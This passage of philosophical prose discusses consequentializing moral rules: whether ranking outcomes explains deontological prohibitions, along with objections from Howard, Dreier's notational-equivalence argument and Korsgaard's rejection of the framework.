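Philosophers who think the ranking does explain the rule reply that we have independent views about what people ought to prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who perhaps ought to turn her daughter in to the police. Many people would say that she ought to do it and also that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. A ranking based on what she ought to prefer may therefore conflict with the rule, which a ranking copied from the rule could never do. If they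 conflict, we have to revise one of the two judgments. This seems the best reply to the charge of gimmickry, but it gives up the guarantee that every plausible theory has a consequentialist version.

Christopher Howard objects that even a well-supported ranking gives the wrong reason. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. If you refuse because you prefer to keep your own hands clean, you seem to be thinking about yourself rather than your victim. The Encyclopedia answers that your preference may itself come from the respect you owe the victim. The victim's worth then explains what you ought to prefer, which explains what you ought to do. This is possible, but the victim's worth could also explain the prohibition directly, so a defender has to show what the preference adds.

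Dreier defends consequentializing in another way, on the grounds that two theories which always agree about what we ought to do are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If so, neither explains more than the other, and the charge of gimmickry applies equally to both. But then it is hard to see why anyone should prefer the consequentialist notation. We could just as well turn utilitarianism into a theory about respect for persons by claiming that an act shows proper respect if and only if it produces the most happiness.

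The comparison with temperature may also be too strong, because nothing we learn about the water could make its Celsius and Fahrenheit readings disagree, but a new belief can make two moral views that now agree disagree. The Encyclopedia describes someone who thinks that an act is right because God wills it, and that God wills us to produce the most happiness. He agrees with a utilitarian about every act. But if he became convinced that God willed cruelty, he would have to conclude that cruelty was right, and the utilitarian wouldn't.

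Some philosophers reject the whole framework. Korsgaard (1993) complains that moral philosophers keep assuming that "the business of morality is to bring something about". Even the term "side constraint" seems to her to reflect this assumption, because it presents moral rules as restrictions on how we pursue our goals. Someone who agrees with her can explain why a large negative term seemed to miss the point in the case of the college don. On this view, we needn't first treat the better college policy as a reason to kill him and then find something to outweigh it.
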